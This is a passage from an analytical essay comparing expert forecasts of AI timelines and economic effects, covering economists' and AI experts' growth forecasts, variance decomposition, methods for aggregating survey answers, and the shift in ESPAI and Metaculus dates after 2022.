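Economists and AI experts differ most clearly on economic growth after rapid AI progress. The economists' median forecast was 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, which would make it 2.8 times as large over the same period. The gap is wider among the highest forecasts, with a quarter of AI experts expecting growth of at least 10% and a quarter of economists expecting at least 4.5%.

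The size of this gap is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the median is 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts. But LEAP's panel gave similar answers about growth up to 2050, with medians of 4.0% for economists, 5.5% for computer scientists and 6.0% for people from AI companies and policy organisations. Because economists gave the lower forecast in two surveys with different mixtures of experts, the difference is probably not due to chance.

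Economists and AI experts gave much closer forecasts for labour force participation, which was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists expected it to fall even without fast progress in AI, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's contribution to the fall by comparing the economists' 2050 forecasts in the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they rounded to 10 million. This estimate assumes that AI takes no jobs in the slow scenario, even though AI in that scenario does half of the shorter freelance software work.

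The two groups also disagreed about who would benefit. Assuming rapid AI progress, AI experts expected workers to receive 40% of economic output in 2050, while economists expected 45%. The AI experts also expected a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000), even though they forecast faster growth.

Economists' growth forecasts are modest compared with predictions of an economic explosion, but higher than most official forecasts. Their overall forecast for 2045–49 is 2.5% growth, while the two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues found are 1.3% and 1.6%. The United States last had a ten-year period with growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post summarising the paper.

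Economists explained in writing why capable AI might not raise growth further. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption, since decades passed between the arrival of electricity, cars and personal computers and their measurable effect on productivity. Others mentioned ageing, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some pointed out that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 put more weight on AI making scientific discoveries. None of these arguments requires a particular date for AGI, so Maria and Ben could have made them too.

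### Splitting up the disagreement

In *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how much of the variance in the forecasts came from the speed of AI progress and how much from its economic effects. Variance grows when individuals are less certain and when they disagree more with each other.

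They calculated it in four steps:

1. For overall growth and for growth in the rapid scenario, each respondent had given a median and the values with a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each set.
2. They worked out what the respondent must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined, using her overall forecast, her rapid forecast and her probability for the rapid scenario.
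3. They pooled the group. This is like picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using her probabilities, then drawing a growth rate from her forecast for that scenario.
4. They divided the variance of the pooled forecasts into uncertainty within individual forecasters and disagreement between them, both about which scenario would happen and about growth within each one.

They illustrate the method with two made-up forecasters. The first gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both are fairly sure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid one and 0.6 otherwise. The table compares this pair with the real economists.

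| Source of variance | Made-up pair, growth | Economists, growth 2025–29 | Economists, growth 2045–49 | Economists, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals unsure of the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individuals unsure which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
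| Disagreement about the chance of each scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The made-up pair disagree more about the chance of rapid AI progress, which accounts for 11% of the variance, than about its effects, which account for 3%. The economists disagree mostly about the effects. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario contributes about fifty times as much to the variance as disagreement about how likely the scenario is. Most of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them.

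The formula for the last row explains why it is so small. If pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gives to the rapid scenario, and m_R and m_S are the group's average growth forecasts with and without rapid progress, then

disagreement about the chance of each scenario = Var(pᵢ) × (m_R − m_S)²

For the made-up pair, Var(pᵢ) is 0.0225 and the averages are 7.6% and 2.24%, which gives 0.0225 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 0.65, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. For the economists, the published results imply that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and that the averages are about one point apart, which gives 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, or 0.3% of a total variance of about 2.2.

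The economists' probabilities of rapid progress vary quite a lot, but most economists don't think rapid progress would affect growth much. If an economist thinks it would add one point to growth, raising her probability from 10% to 20% raises her growth forecast by only a tenth of a point. The result depends on the expected effect being this small. If the averages were ten points apart and nothing else changed, the last row would be 100 times larger, at 0.64, and would exceed the 0.36 that now comes from disagreement about outcomes. In practice, people who expected such large effects would probably also disagree more about their size.

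Cunningham could therefore be right about the public debate, in which some people expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these economists. The comparison with LEAP supports the narrower finding. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability in LEAP and 10% in the main survey, but both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5% for 2025–29.

### What the split cannot show

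Karger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". Their more detailed results only partly support that description. Of the 16.1% that comes from disagreement about 2025–29 growth within a scenario, 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario and 10.5 from the slow and moderate ones. For participation in 2050, 32.2 of the 39.7 points come from the slow and moderate scenarios.

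Those scenarios include some impressive AI, and the economists gave them most of the probability, so their large contribution is unsurprising. But forecasts for a slower world can also differ because one economist expects high immigration and another expects a trade war, and the method cannot separate these differences from disagreement about AI. Still, disagreement about the economy in the rapid scenario alone contributes far more than disagreement about how likely that scenario is, which contributes only 0.3%.

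A more serious problem is that the first growth forecast covers 2025–29, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. An economist who expected AI to transform growth within a year of reaching the rapid scenario could still give a low forecast, because the forecast period would end before AI reached that scenario. The forecast may therefore understate how much the scenarios matter for growth.

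The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because nobody told respondents what AI would do after 2030. Two economists could both be certain of the moderate scenario for 2030, while one expects AGI in 2033 and the other in 2070. Their growth forecasts for 2045–49 would probably be very different because of this difference in timing. But since they agree about 2030, the method would count the whole difference as disagreement about economic effects.

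In this study, disagreement about AI's abilities in 2030 explains little of the disagreement about growth and employment. The study can't show that the timeline gaps between communities are unimportant for the economy, because most of those gaps concern dates after 2030.

The researchers' exclusion of inconsistent forecasts could also have made disagreement about AI look smaller. Depending on the question, they excluded up to about a fifth of economists' forecasts for this reason. Forecasts are inconsistent when an economist gives the rapid scenario a high probability and very uncertain results but gives a narrow range overall, so the exclusions may have removed some of the economists for whom AI progress mattered most.

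Some respondents also pictured a different AI from the one in the written scenario, usually with better software and worse robots. Karger and colleagues see this consistency as a sign that differences in interpretation had little effect. But it also means that some respondents based their forecasts for the rapid scenario on a less capable set of machines than the one described, which could help explain why forecast growth stayed below 4%.

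### Who answered

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. With so few replies, nonresponse bias could be large. Payment of $100 an hour probably helped, but experts who think such forecasts are pointless may still have been unwilling to spend eight hours on them.

The 69 economists were not a cross-section of their profession. Forty-three worked on growth and technological change, and 24 on the economics of AI. Only two came from the separate group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, although the Forecasting Research Institute calls all of them leading economists. About 58% had at least 1,000 citations, and 37% had published in one of the discipline's five top journals. The participants were younger and more often European than the invitees as a whole.

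Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented continents and experience levels. This lowered the growth forecasts and made the participation forecasts more extreme, but the changes were well within the forecasters' uncertainty. We can't learn from weighting what economists in other fields think. A labor economist might pay more attention to lost jobs, and an AI specialist may have chosen the subject because she already expected it to matter. The LEAP economists, most of them professors, are a useful check, and their growth forecast for the rapid scenario was only half a percentage point higher.

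The views of AI company staff are harder to assess. The researchers sent them 2,209 invitations, counting duplicates, and received 30 completed surveys. About four-fifths of the invitations went to people at heavily funded AI companies, and the rest went to developers at organisations with leading models. The 27 people in the final sample therefore cannot represent the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The main results also combine them with the 25 policy researchers, which could hide a difference between the two groups.

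The gap between economists and AI company staff may be larger than the survey suggests. Staff who expect AI to transform the world soon may be especially unwilling to spend a day forecasting labor force participation rates, although they could also be more likely to take part. If half of the AI experts, instead of a quarter, had expected growth of 10% or more in the rapid scenario, their median forecast would have been at least 10%.

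### A superforecaster's objections

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) is a critique by one of the superforecasters who took part. He had not kept his answers, so he quoted the ones he gave to LEAP's version in February. He gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 3%, 48% and 49%, and he forecast US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the economy would grow more than 250-fold. He gave only a 10% chance that growth would be slower than 11% a year.

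His probability for rapid progress explains very little of this. If the median economist adopted his probabilities but kept her own growth forecasts for 2045–49 (2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate and 3.5% in the rapid), her overall forecast would be about

0.03 × 2.0% + 0.48 × 2.8% + 0.49 × 3.5% = 3.1%

She would still be almost 29 points below him. Much of that gap could come from different expectations about what AI will be able to do in 2035, which the survey had no place to record. Bayesian Investor explained that he expected AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The gap may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that effects matter more than timing.

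He also doubts that forecasters can separate AI's abilities from its adoption more than ten years ahead. Electric motors could not redesign a factory around themselves, but capable AI might start companies staffed mainly by AI, which would take business from companies slow to change. This is a good reason not to assume AI will spread at the speed of electricity, but it doesn't establish how fast AI will spread, because the new companies would still need power, equipment, customers and legal permission to operate.

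He also complains that respondents relied too heavily on historical growth rates. The survey displayed past data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards familiar numbers. They could measure the effect by hiding the historical chart from a random half of respondents. But history is relevant, and a forecaster who starts from 2.5% and asks what would have to change isn't necessarily making a mistake.

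The rapid scenario may also be milder than what some people in the AI industry expect. It includes machines that surpass people at most tasks but does not specify how many there would be or how quickly they would improve. Someone could choose it while imagining either a few thousand expensive AI researchers or billions of cheap ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about progress.

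Bayesian Investor concludes that many of the forecasts are probably too cautious by a factor of about ten. His arguments show how growth could be that fast, but not that it is likely. He was also an outlier, giving rapid progress a higher probability than any other superforecaster in the study.

### When would economists expect explosive growth?

The other surveys of economists that Karger and colleagues describe do not ask when a growth explosion will happen. In 2025, the Clark Center's panel of prominent US economists considered whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next ten years. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. LEAP's February survey also asked for growth rates over set periods rather than the year growth would reach a chosen rate. Its long-range growth question covered 2030 to 2050, according to Bayesian Investor.

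In the main study, the economists' pooled forecast was only a 10% chance that growth would average more than 8.4% in 2045–49, even assuming rapid progress by 2030. They must have thought growth of 15%, the level that the XPT tournament used for the world economy, even less likely. If there is a date by which they would give growth that fast a 50% chance, it is probably after 2050.

A short boom is the main exception. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while companies were adopting AI and would slow once they had finished. If adoption took place between 2040 and 2045, a forecast for 2045–49 would miss the peak. To find a date for explosive growth, researchers would have to ask economists for the first year in which output rises by at least 15%, and accept "never" as an answer. Also asking them for their AGI date would show how long they expect the economy to take to respond.

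## Do the gaps depend on how answers are combined?

Even if economists did give dates for AGI, researchers would have to combine dozens of different answers into one. LEAP and XPT report the median, or middle answer. ESPAI fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The choice of method can change the size of the gap between two groups, and even whether there is a gap at all. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) applies several methods to ESPAI's 2023 data.

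### Fitting a curve to three points

Of the gamma distribution's two parameters, the shape, k, controls how slowly the probability builds up at first, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. The probability that AI reaches the milestone within t years is

F(t; k, θ) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise

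[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

The median answers to the 2023 fixed-probabilities question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives about 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, so fitting a curve would barely change the answers of someone who gave these numbers. AI Impacts averaged 1,714 such curves to get its 2047 date for HLMI.

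Some people's answers fit much less well. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski blames the squared errors, which treat a miss of five points near 50% as no worse than a miss of five points near 99%. He prefers log loss, which heavily penalises a curve that is almost certain when the respondent was not:

−Σ [pⱼ log F(tⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ) log(1 − F(tⱼ))]

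Adamczewski informally estimates that minimizing squared errors produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. Yet the aggregate forecast hardly changed after switching to log loss, or after replacing the gamma with other standard distributions or with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points. (The method behind the flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.) He does not fully understand why the effect is so small. One reason may be that most gamma fits are acceptable, and the very poor ones miss the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer.

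The gamma distribution is therefore unlikely to be responsible for gaps between groups, although Adamczewski did not test this by region or employer.

Researchers must convert answers of "never" into a number of years before they can fit a curve to them. Grace and colleagues originally used the largest number of years that any other respondent gave, then settled on 100 million years in 2023. They report that the exact limit did not affect the results. To see why, suppose someone answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points almost reaches 100% within a few centuries, so it misses the third answer by ten points whether "never" is set to a million years or 100 million.

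### Averages and medians

Researchers can combine curves either by choosing a year and combining the probabilities people give for it, or by choosing a probability and combining the years in which each curve reaches it.

Averaging the years works badly because an answer can be too early by only a few years but too late by millions. In 2023, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years, and the median was 50 years. Four answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would produce that mean among the 875 people who received the question.

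The median gives the same result whether it is taken over people's probabilities for a given year or over their dates for a given probability. Adamczewski had not written down a proof, but it is short for an odd number of people whose probability curves rise over time. If more than half of them give at least a 50% probability by 2045, then the median probability for 2045 is at least 50%, and the median 50% date is 2045 or earlier. If fewer than half do, both statements are false. The median 50% date is therefore also the year in which the median probability reaches 50%.

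A small example shows how the choice between the mean and the median can affect a gap. Each person has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with k = 1. If her 50% date is m years away, her probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). In group A, the three 50% dates are 10, 20 and 30 years away. The average probability reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/30) = 1.5

which happens after 17.7 years. Group B is identical except that its third member gives 200 years instead of 30.

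| | Group A | Group B | Group B if the third person says "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 50% dates | 10, 20, 30 years | 10, 20, 200 years | 10, 20 years, never |
| Median date | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Date from averaged curves | 17.7 years | 25.5 years | 29.0 years |
| Mean of the dates | 20 years | 77 years | No finite date |

A and B have the same median, but their averaged curves give dates almost eight years apart, and one person accounts for the whole gap. Even if she says "never", though, the group's date moves only to 29 years, because her probability cannot fall below zero.

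The median can also create a large gap from a small difference. If 51 people in a group of 100 give a date 20 years away and the other 49 give a date 200 years away, the median is 20 years. In a second group with those numbers reversed, the median is 200 years. The groups differ by only two people, and their averaged curves reach 50% at similar times, after 50.5 and 53.6 years. Medians are safest when many people hold views near the middle, and averages are safer when a group is split into two camps.

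### How much the rule changed the 2023 dates

The raw answers that Adamczewski published allow a direct comparison for HLMI, with each answer format kept separate.

| Question format | Date from averaged curves | Median respondent's date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 2040 | 2043 |
| Fixed years | 2057 | 2063 |

The median respondent's date is three to six years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the published date of 2047 a "median estimate", although that date comes from averaged curves.

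The rule for combining answers matters more for low probabilities. Among people who received the fixed-years question, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, but the median was 10%, because a minority gave high probabilities that raised the average. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, so using the median makes both early and very late arrival look less likely.

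The difference is greater for full automation of labor (FAOL), where the average chance within 50 years was 24.7% and the median was 10%. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves formed large clusters near 0% and 100%, much like the two camps in the example. Opinion about HLMI was less sharply split, so its median is less likely to jump if a few people change their answers.

In his preferred forecast, Adamczewski also combines the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions, giving each question equal weight, because he regards the two as different wordings of one question.

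| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for FAOL, not 2110. The curve is so flat there that six years corresponds to about three percentage points.)

A post on the forum LessWrong presented this reanalysis under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. But most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, not from using the median. When Adamczewski applied his preferred method to the two questions separately, he got 50% dates very similar to the published ones.

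He combines the questions because people who cite the survey usually choose the earlier date. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. A combined date would prevent that selection, but it would also hide the survey's largest wording effect. It could also distort comparisons between groups unless each group's answers contained the same mixture of the two questions.

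Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. Another option is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each person's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds from all N people together, takes the Nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. It responds more strongly to extreme views than the average does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%.

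The rule breaks down on ESPAI's data because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero can pull the whole group's probability to zero. Adamczewski replaced the most extreme probabilities with milder ones, but the result resembled the ordinary average only when he raised everything below about 10% to that level and lowered everything above about 90% to that level. In effect, the ordinary average treats a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance as the same. That is hard to justify if the people who gave tiny probabilities had good reasons, but sensible if they were overconfident.

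The choice may matter less in other data. Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a different set of AGI forecasts and combined them by the geometric rule. He got a 50% date of 2043 and called the results "pretty similar" to the original ones.

### Differences within groups

No matter how researchers combine the answers, a single date per group doesn't show how much its members disagree. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities question in 2023, the middle 70% gave dates from 2030 to 2073 for a 50% chance of HLMI. That 43-year range is almost four times the 11-year gap between researchers educated in Asia and everyone else. Among those who received the fixed-years version, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years between 4% and 75%.

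Grace and colleagues show this disagreement by plotting a random selection of individual curves behind the average. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the curves, because shading the middle 95% would cover almost the entire plot. For his combined forecast, the shaded area runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording, so it overstates how much people would disagree if they all answered the same question.

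*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* separates disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. If μᵢ is the mean of expert i's forecast and σᵢ² its variance, then

total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

The first term is individual uncertainty, and the second is disagreement. LEAP used this calculation for the questions in its first three waves that asked for a range, and found a nearly even split of 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the split was 53% uncertainty and 47% disagreement. Experts as a group forecast a higher share than the public did, but a quarter of them gave central forecasts of 9% or less, below the public's median of 10%.

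None of those questions was about when AGI will arrive. The ESPAI answers allow a rough version of the same calculation, using logarithms so that very late dates do not dominate. The median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.90 for a typical person's own uncertainty. The middle 70% of respondents' dates for a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years away, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 for disagreement between people. Squaring these gives 0.81 and 0.90, so disagreement accounts for about 53% of the total variance. This is close to LEAP's result, though it assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale.

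The regional gap looks modest by this measure. Suppose the Asian group's date was 17 years away in 2023 and everyone else's was 28. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.95, a random member of the Asian group would give an earlier date than a random member of the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Region would account for only about 7% of the disagreement between individuals. Knowing where a researcher studied would improve a guess about her timeline only a little, even though the group averages differ by more than a decade.

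Combining everyone's forecasts into one wide distribution helps measure disagreement, but it may not give the most accurate forecast. LEAP's report cites research showing that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. ESPAI's curve is also an average, so even if every researcher were well calibrated, the group's 10% and 90% dates would not be.

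### Which gaps have had a second check

The regional gap in 2016 has the best support, because the averaged curves and the regression on individuals' dates gave similar ratios between the North American and Asian groups (about 2.5 and 2.9). A few people with extreme answers could not easily have produced both results. Adamczewski's reanalysis did not separate the regions, so it cannot serve as a second check of the 2023 gap.

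| Difference between groups | How researchers measured it | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and North American degrees, 2016 | Averaged curves | Regression on individual dates; similar ratio |
| Asian degrees and all others, 2023 | Averaged curves; rule for the 11 years not stated | None reported |
| Academia and industry, 2019 | Regression on individual dates | None reported |
| Superforecasters and experts, XPT and LEAP | Median answers | None reported for the AGI dates |
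| Fixed years and fixed probabilities, 2023 | Averaged curves | Median answers; about twice as many years under both |
| FAOL and HLMI, 2023 | Averaged curves | Median of flexible curves; similar 50% dates |

The two wording effects in the last rows remain when answers are combined by a different rule, which helps to show that a few unusual respondents did not cause them. The gaps between superforecasters and experts need this check more, because so few people gave a date for advanced AI in XPT that a median could move by years if two or three of them changed their answers. Averaging the curves would show whether the 14-year gap depends on whose answers happened to fall in the middle.

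The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts of economic growth after rapid AI progress probably does depend on how answers are combined. The AI experts' highest forecasts were much further above their group's median than the economists' highest forecasts were above theirs, so comparing averages instead of medians would probably show a wider gap.

Comparisons between surveys can mix the two rules for combining answers, and comparing ESPAI's 2042 with LEAP's 2050 may do this. If the 2042 date also comes from averaged curves, and the median respondent's date was again three to six years later, the comparable ESPAI date would be 2045 to 2048. That would leave a gap of two to five years before adjusting for the surveys' different milestones.

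The 2042 date may not come from averaged curves. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, and the code offers both rules. For the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059 instead of the earlier 2060, which may mean the organisers recalculated it. But the date for the 2023 round is still 2047, so if they recalculated that too, the new analysis made little difference.

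## Did the groups move together after 2022?

ESPAI's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 18 years over the next two and a half years.

| ESPAI round | 10% date | 50% date | Years until the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 |

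The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. Portfolio describes the change as a fall from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the first survey and the last, and the other 19 come from the forecast date moving earlier.

The 10% date, by contrast, moved slightly later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. So the 2023 respondents thought HLMI was slightly less likely in the 2020s, but much more likely by mid-century, than the 2016 respondents had. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 36 years to 20.

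The newest ESPAI answers were nearly two years old by October 2026. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gave 2047 as the latest large-survey figure, although respondents had already moved to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Quoting 2042 as what AI researchers think now is a similar mistake, because ESPAI has no data from 2025 or 2026.

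### New opinions or new respondents?

The largest drop, from 2060 to 2047, took about fourteen months. AI Impacts asked mostly the same questions in both rounds but invited authors from six venues instead of two, so new respondents who gave earlier dates might have contributed to the drop.

Adding new venues to the survey explains little of the fall in dates. Authors from the original and added venues gave HLMI dates only three months apart. Those from the added venues made up 42% of the people who opened the survey, but leaving them out would have moved the overall HLMI date by about a month. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the two groups' dates were six years apart, a small part of that milestone's 48-year fall.

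Grace and colleagues also tested the fall among people who received the fixed-probabilities question, using Yuen's test. This test compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers, so a few replies of "never" could not determine the result. The average time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years (p = 0.0001). About one year of that difference is due to the time between the surveys, because someone who still expected HLMI in the same calendar year would have given a smaller number in 2023.

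Even respondents who received the fixed-years question, the format that produces later estimates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

The difference in completion rates doesn't seem to explain the fall. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, but those who left early seem to have done so after the timing questions. The share who gave a usable HLMI forecast was 62% in both years (461 of 738 in 2022 and 1,714 of 2,778 in 2023).

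Nonresponse is harder to rule out. Linear interpolation between the 2022 round's 10% and 50% dates puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 33%, while the 2023 respondents put it at 50%. In each year, about 85% of the people invited did not reply. For nonresponse alone to produce the 17-point rise, the gap between respondents' and non-respondents' estimates would have had to grow by around 20 points in fourteen months. That seems too large a change, although the release of ChatGPT and the public letters about AI risk could have made people who expect HLMI early more likely to reply.

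The forecasts for narrower milestones also suggest a real change of opinion. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 got earlier dates in 2023 and 11 got later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. In the fixed-probabilities group, seven of the 32 tasks got significantly earlier dates, including transcribing speech and writing a bestselling novel, and none got significantly later ones. Chance alone would have produced one or two significant changes, in either direction.

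Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so a one-year move shortened the wait considerably. If a task's date moves from 2030 in the 2022 survey to 2029 in the 2023 survey, the wait falls from eight years to six, or by a quarter. HLMI's date moved by 13 years, which shortened its wait by a little over a third. However, of the 18 tasks also covered in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, so researchers had become more doubtful about many particular abilities even though they expected HLMI sooner.

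Respondents' other views changed less than their estimated date for HLMI. The share who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The typical researcher seems to have revised the date of HLMI without changing their expectations of what would follow.

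The evidence for the further drop to 2042 is weaker. If 62% of the 1,580 respondents in the 2024 analysis answered the HLMI question, chance could explain a shift of about two years between the rounds, but probably not five. However, the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and a five-year shift requires the average probability to rise by only five to ten points. A modest change in who replied could produce a good part of that rise. Portfolio reports no comparisons by venue or answer format like those that support the earlier fall.

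### Metaculus users moved first

Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car. It doesn't have to be cheaper than a person or do every task, so this milestone is easier to reach than HLMI.

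| Reading | Metaculus date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 | 42 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17–18 |
| Early 2023 | 2039 | 16–17 |
| January 2025 | 2031 | 6–7 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

The 2020 figure comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the October 2022 figure from Hadshar's post on the XPT tournament, and the next two from Grace and colleagues. The last figure comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions, which showed about 1,900 forecasters at the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the change more loosely, as a fall from 50 years to five.

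In 2020, Metaculus users and AI researchers seemed to agree. The users' date of 2062 was within two years of the ESPAI dates from both 2016 and 2022. But by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Metaculus date had moved 22 years earlier, to 2040. ESPAI respondents had given 2060 only a few months before, and the researchers' large move came during the following year. If these dates reflect real opinions, the two groups moved in the same direction, but Metaculus users moved at least several months sooner. Ajeya Cotra's ten-year move also came before ChatGPT, though she is only one person.

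The Metaculus date has moved one to two years later since January 2025. About a year and a half passed between those readings, so users still put general AI six years or slightly more away. Opinion outside ESPAI has therefore stopped moving towards earlier dates, which is a reason for caution about extending ESPAI's downward trend beyond 2024.

The site's forecast date for "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the robot, was 2028 in October 2022 and August 2028 in July 2026, though it may have moved in between. Over the same period, the date for the stronger system moved about eight years earlier. Users had apparently become less convinced that robotics would cause a long delay.

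None of these readings shows that any individual changed their mind, because anyone can join Metaculus or stop forecasting there. Suppose five people answer in 2020 with dates of 2040, 2050, 2062, 2080 and 2100. The median is 2062. Two years later, four newcomers join and all give 2035. The median falls to 2040, though none of the original five changed their forecast. The median can also move later when people with early dates stop forecasting, so the recent move to later dates need not mean that anyone became more sceptical.

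Metaculus could separate the two effects by publishing the median for people who forecast in both periods. The problem is milder in ESPAI because its new respondents come from a defined list of authors, which anyone can check for changes, while no such list exists of people who might have joined Metaculus.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, forecasting markets and models based on computing power. But the people who use these methods aren't isolated from each other. A Metaculus user can read the ESPAI results, a researcher can look up Metaculus before answering a survey, and all of them have tried the same chatbots. When several groups react to the same surprising product, their agreement is much weaker evidence that AGI is near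 than several separate confirmations would be.

### When a gap shrinks without agreement

If everyone's dates come closer, the gaps between groups will often shrink too, even if the groups disagree as much as ever. Take the regional estimates from 2016, which were 30 years for researchers educated in Asia and 74 for those educated in North America. If both groups halve their estimates, the gap falls from 44 years to 22, but the second group's estimate is still about 2.5 times the first's. In general, if two groups expect to wait a and b years, and both multiply the wait by c, then

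new gap = c(b − a), and new ratio = cb/ca = b/a

Researchers might estimate the wait for AGI by dividing the amount of work left by the speed of progress. If they all learn that progress is twice as fast as they had thought, every estimate halves, but the two groups still disagree about how much work is left by the same factor as before.

Other news would lead people to subtract the same number of years from their estimates. If a new model solves a problem that both groups had expected to take ten years, their estimates fall to 20 and 64 years. The gap is still 44 years, but the ratio rises to 3.2. The passing of time has the same effect, even if nobody learns anything. If both groups keep their original calendar dates, those dates will be 20 and 64 years away after ten years.

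Another comparison uses the chance each group gives HLMI of arriving in a particular year, if it has not arrived before then. The figures below are based on the assumption that this chance stays constant over time.

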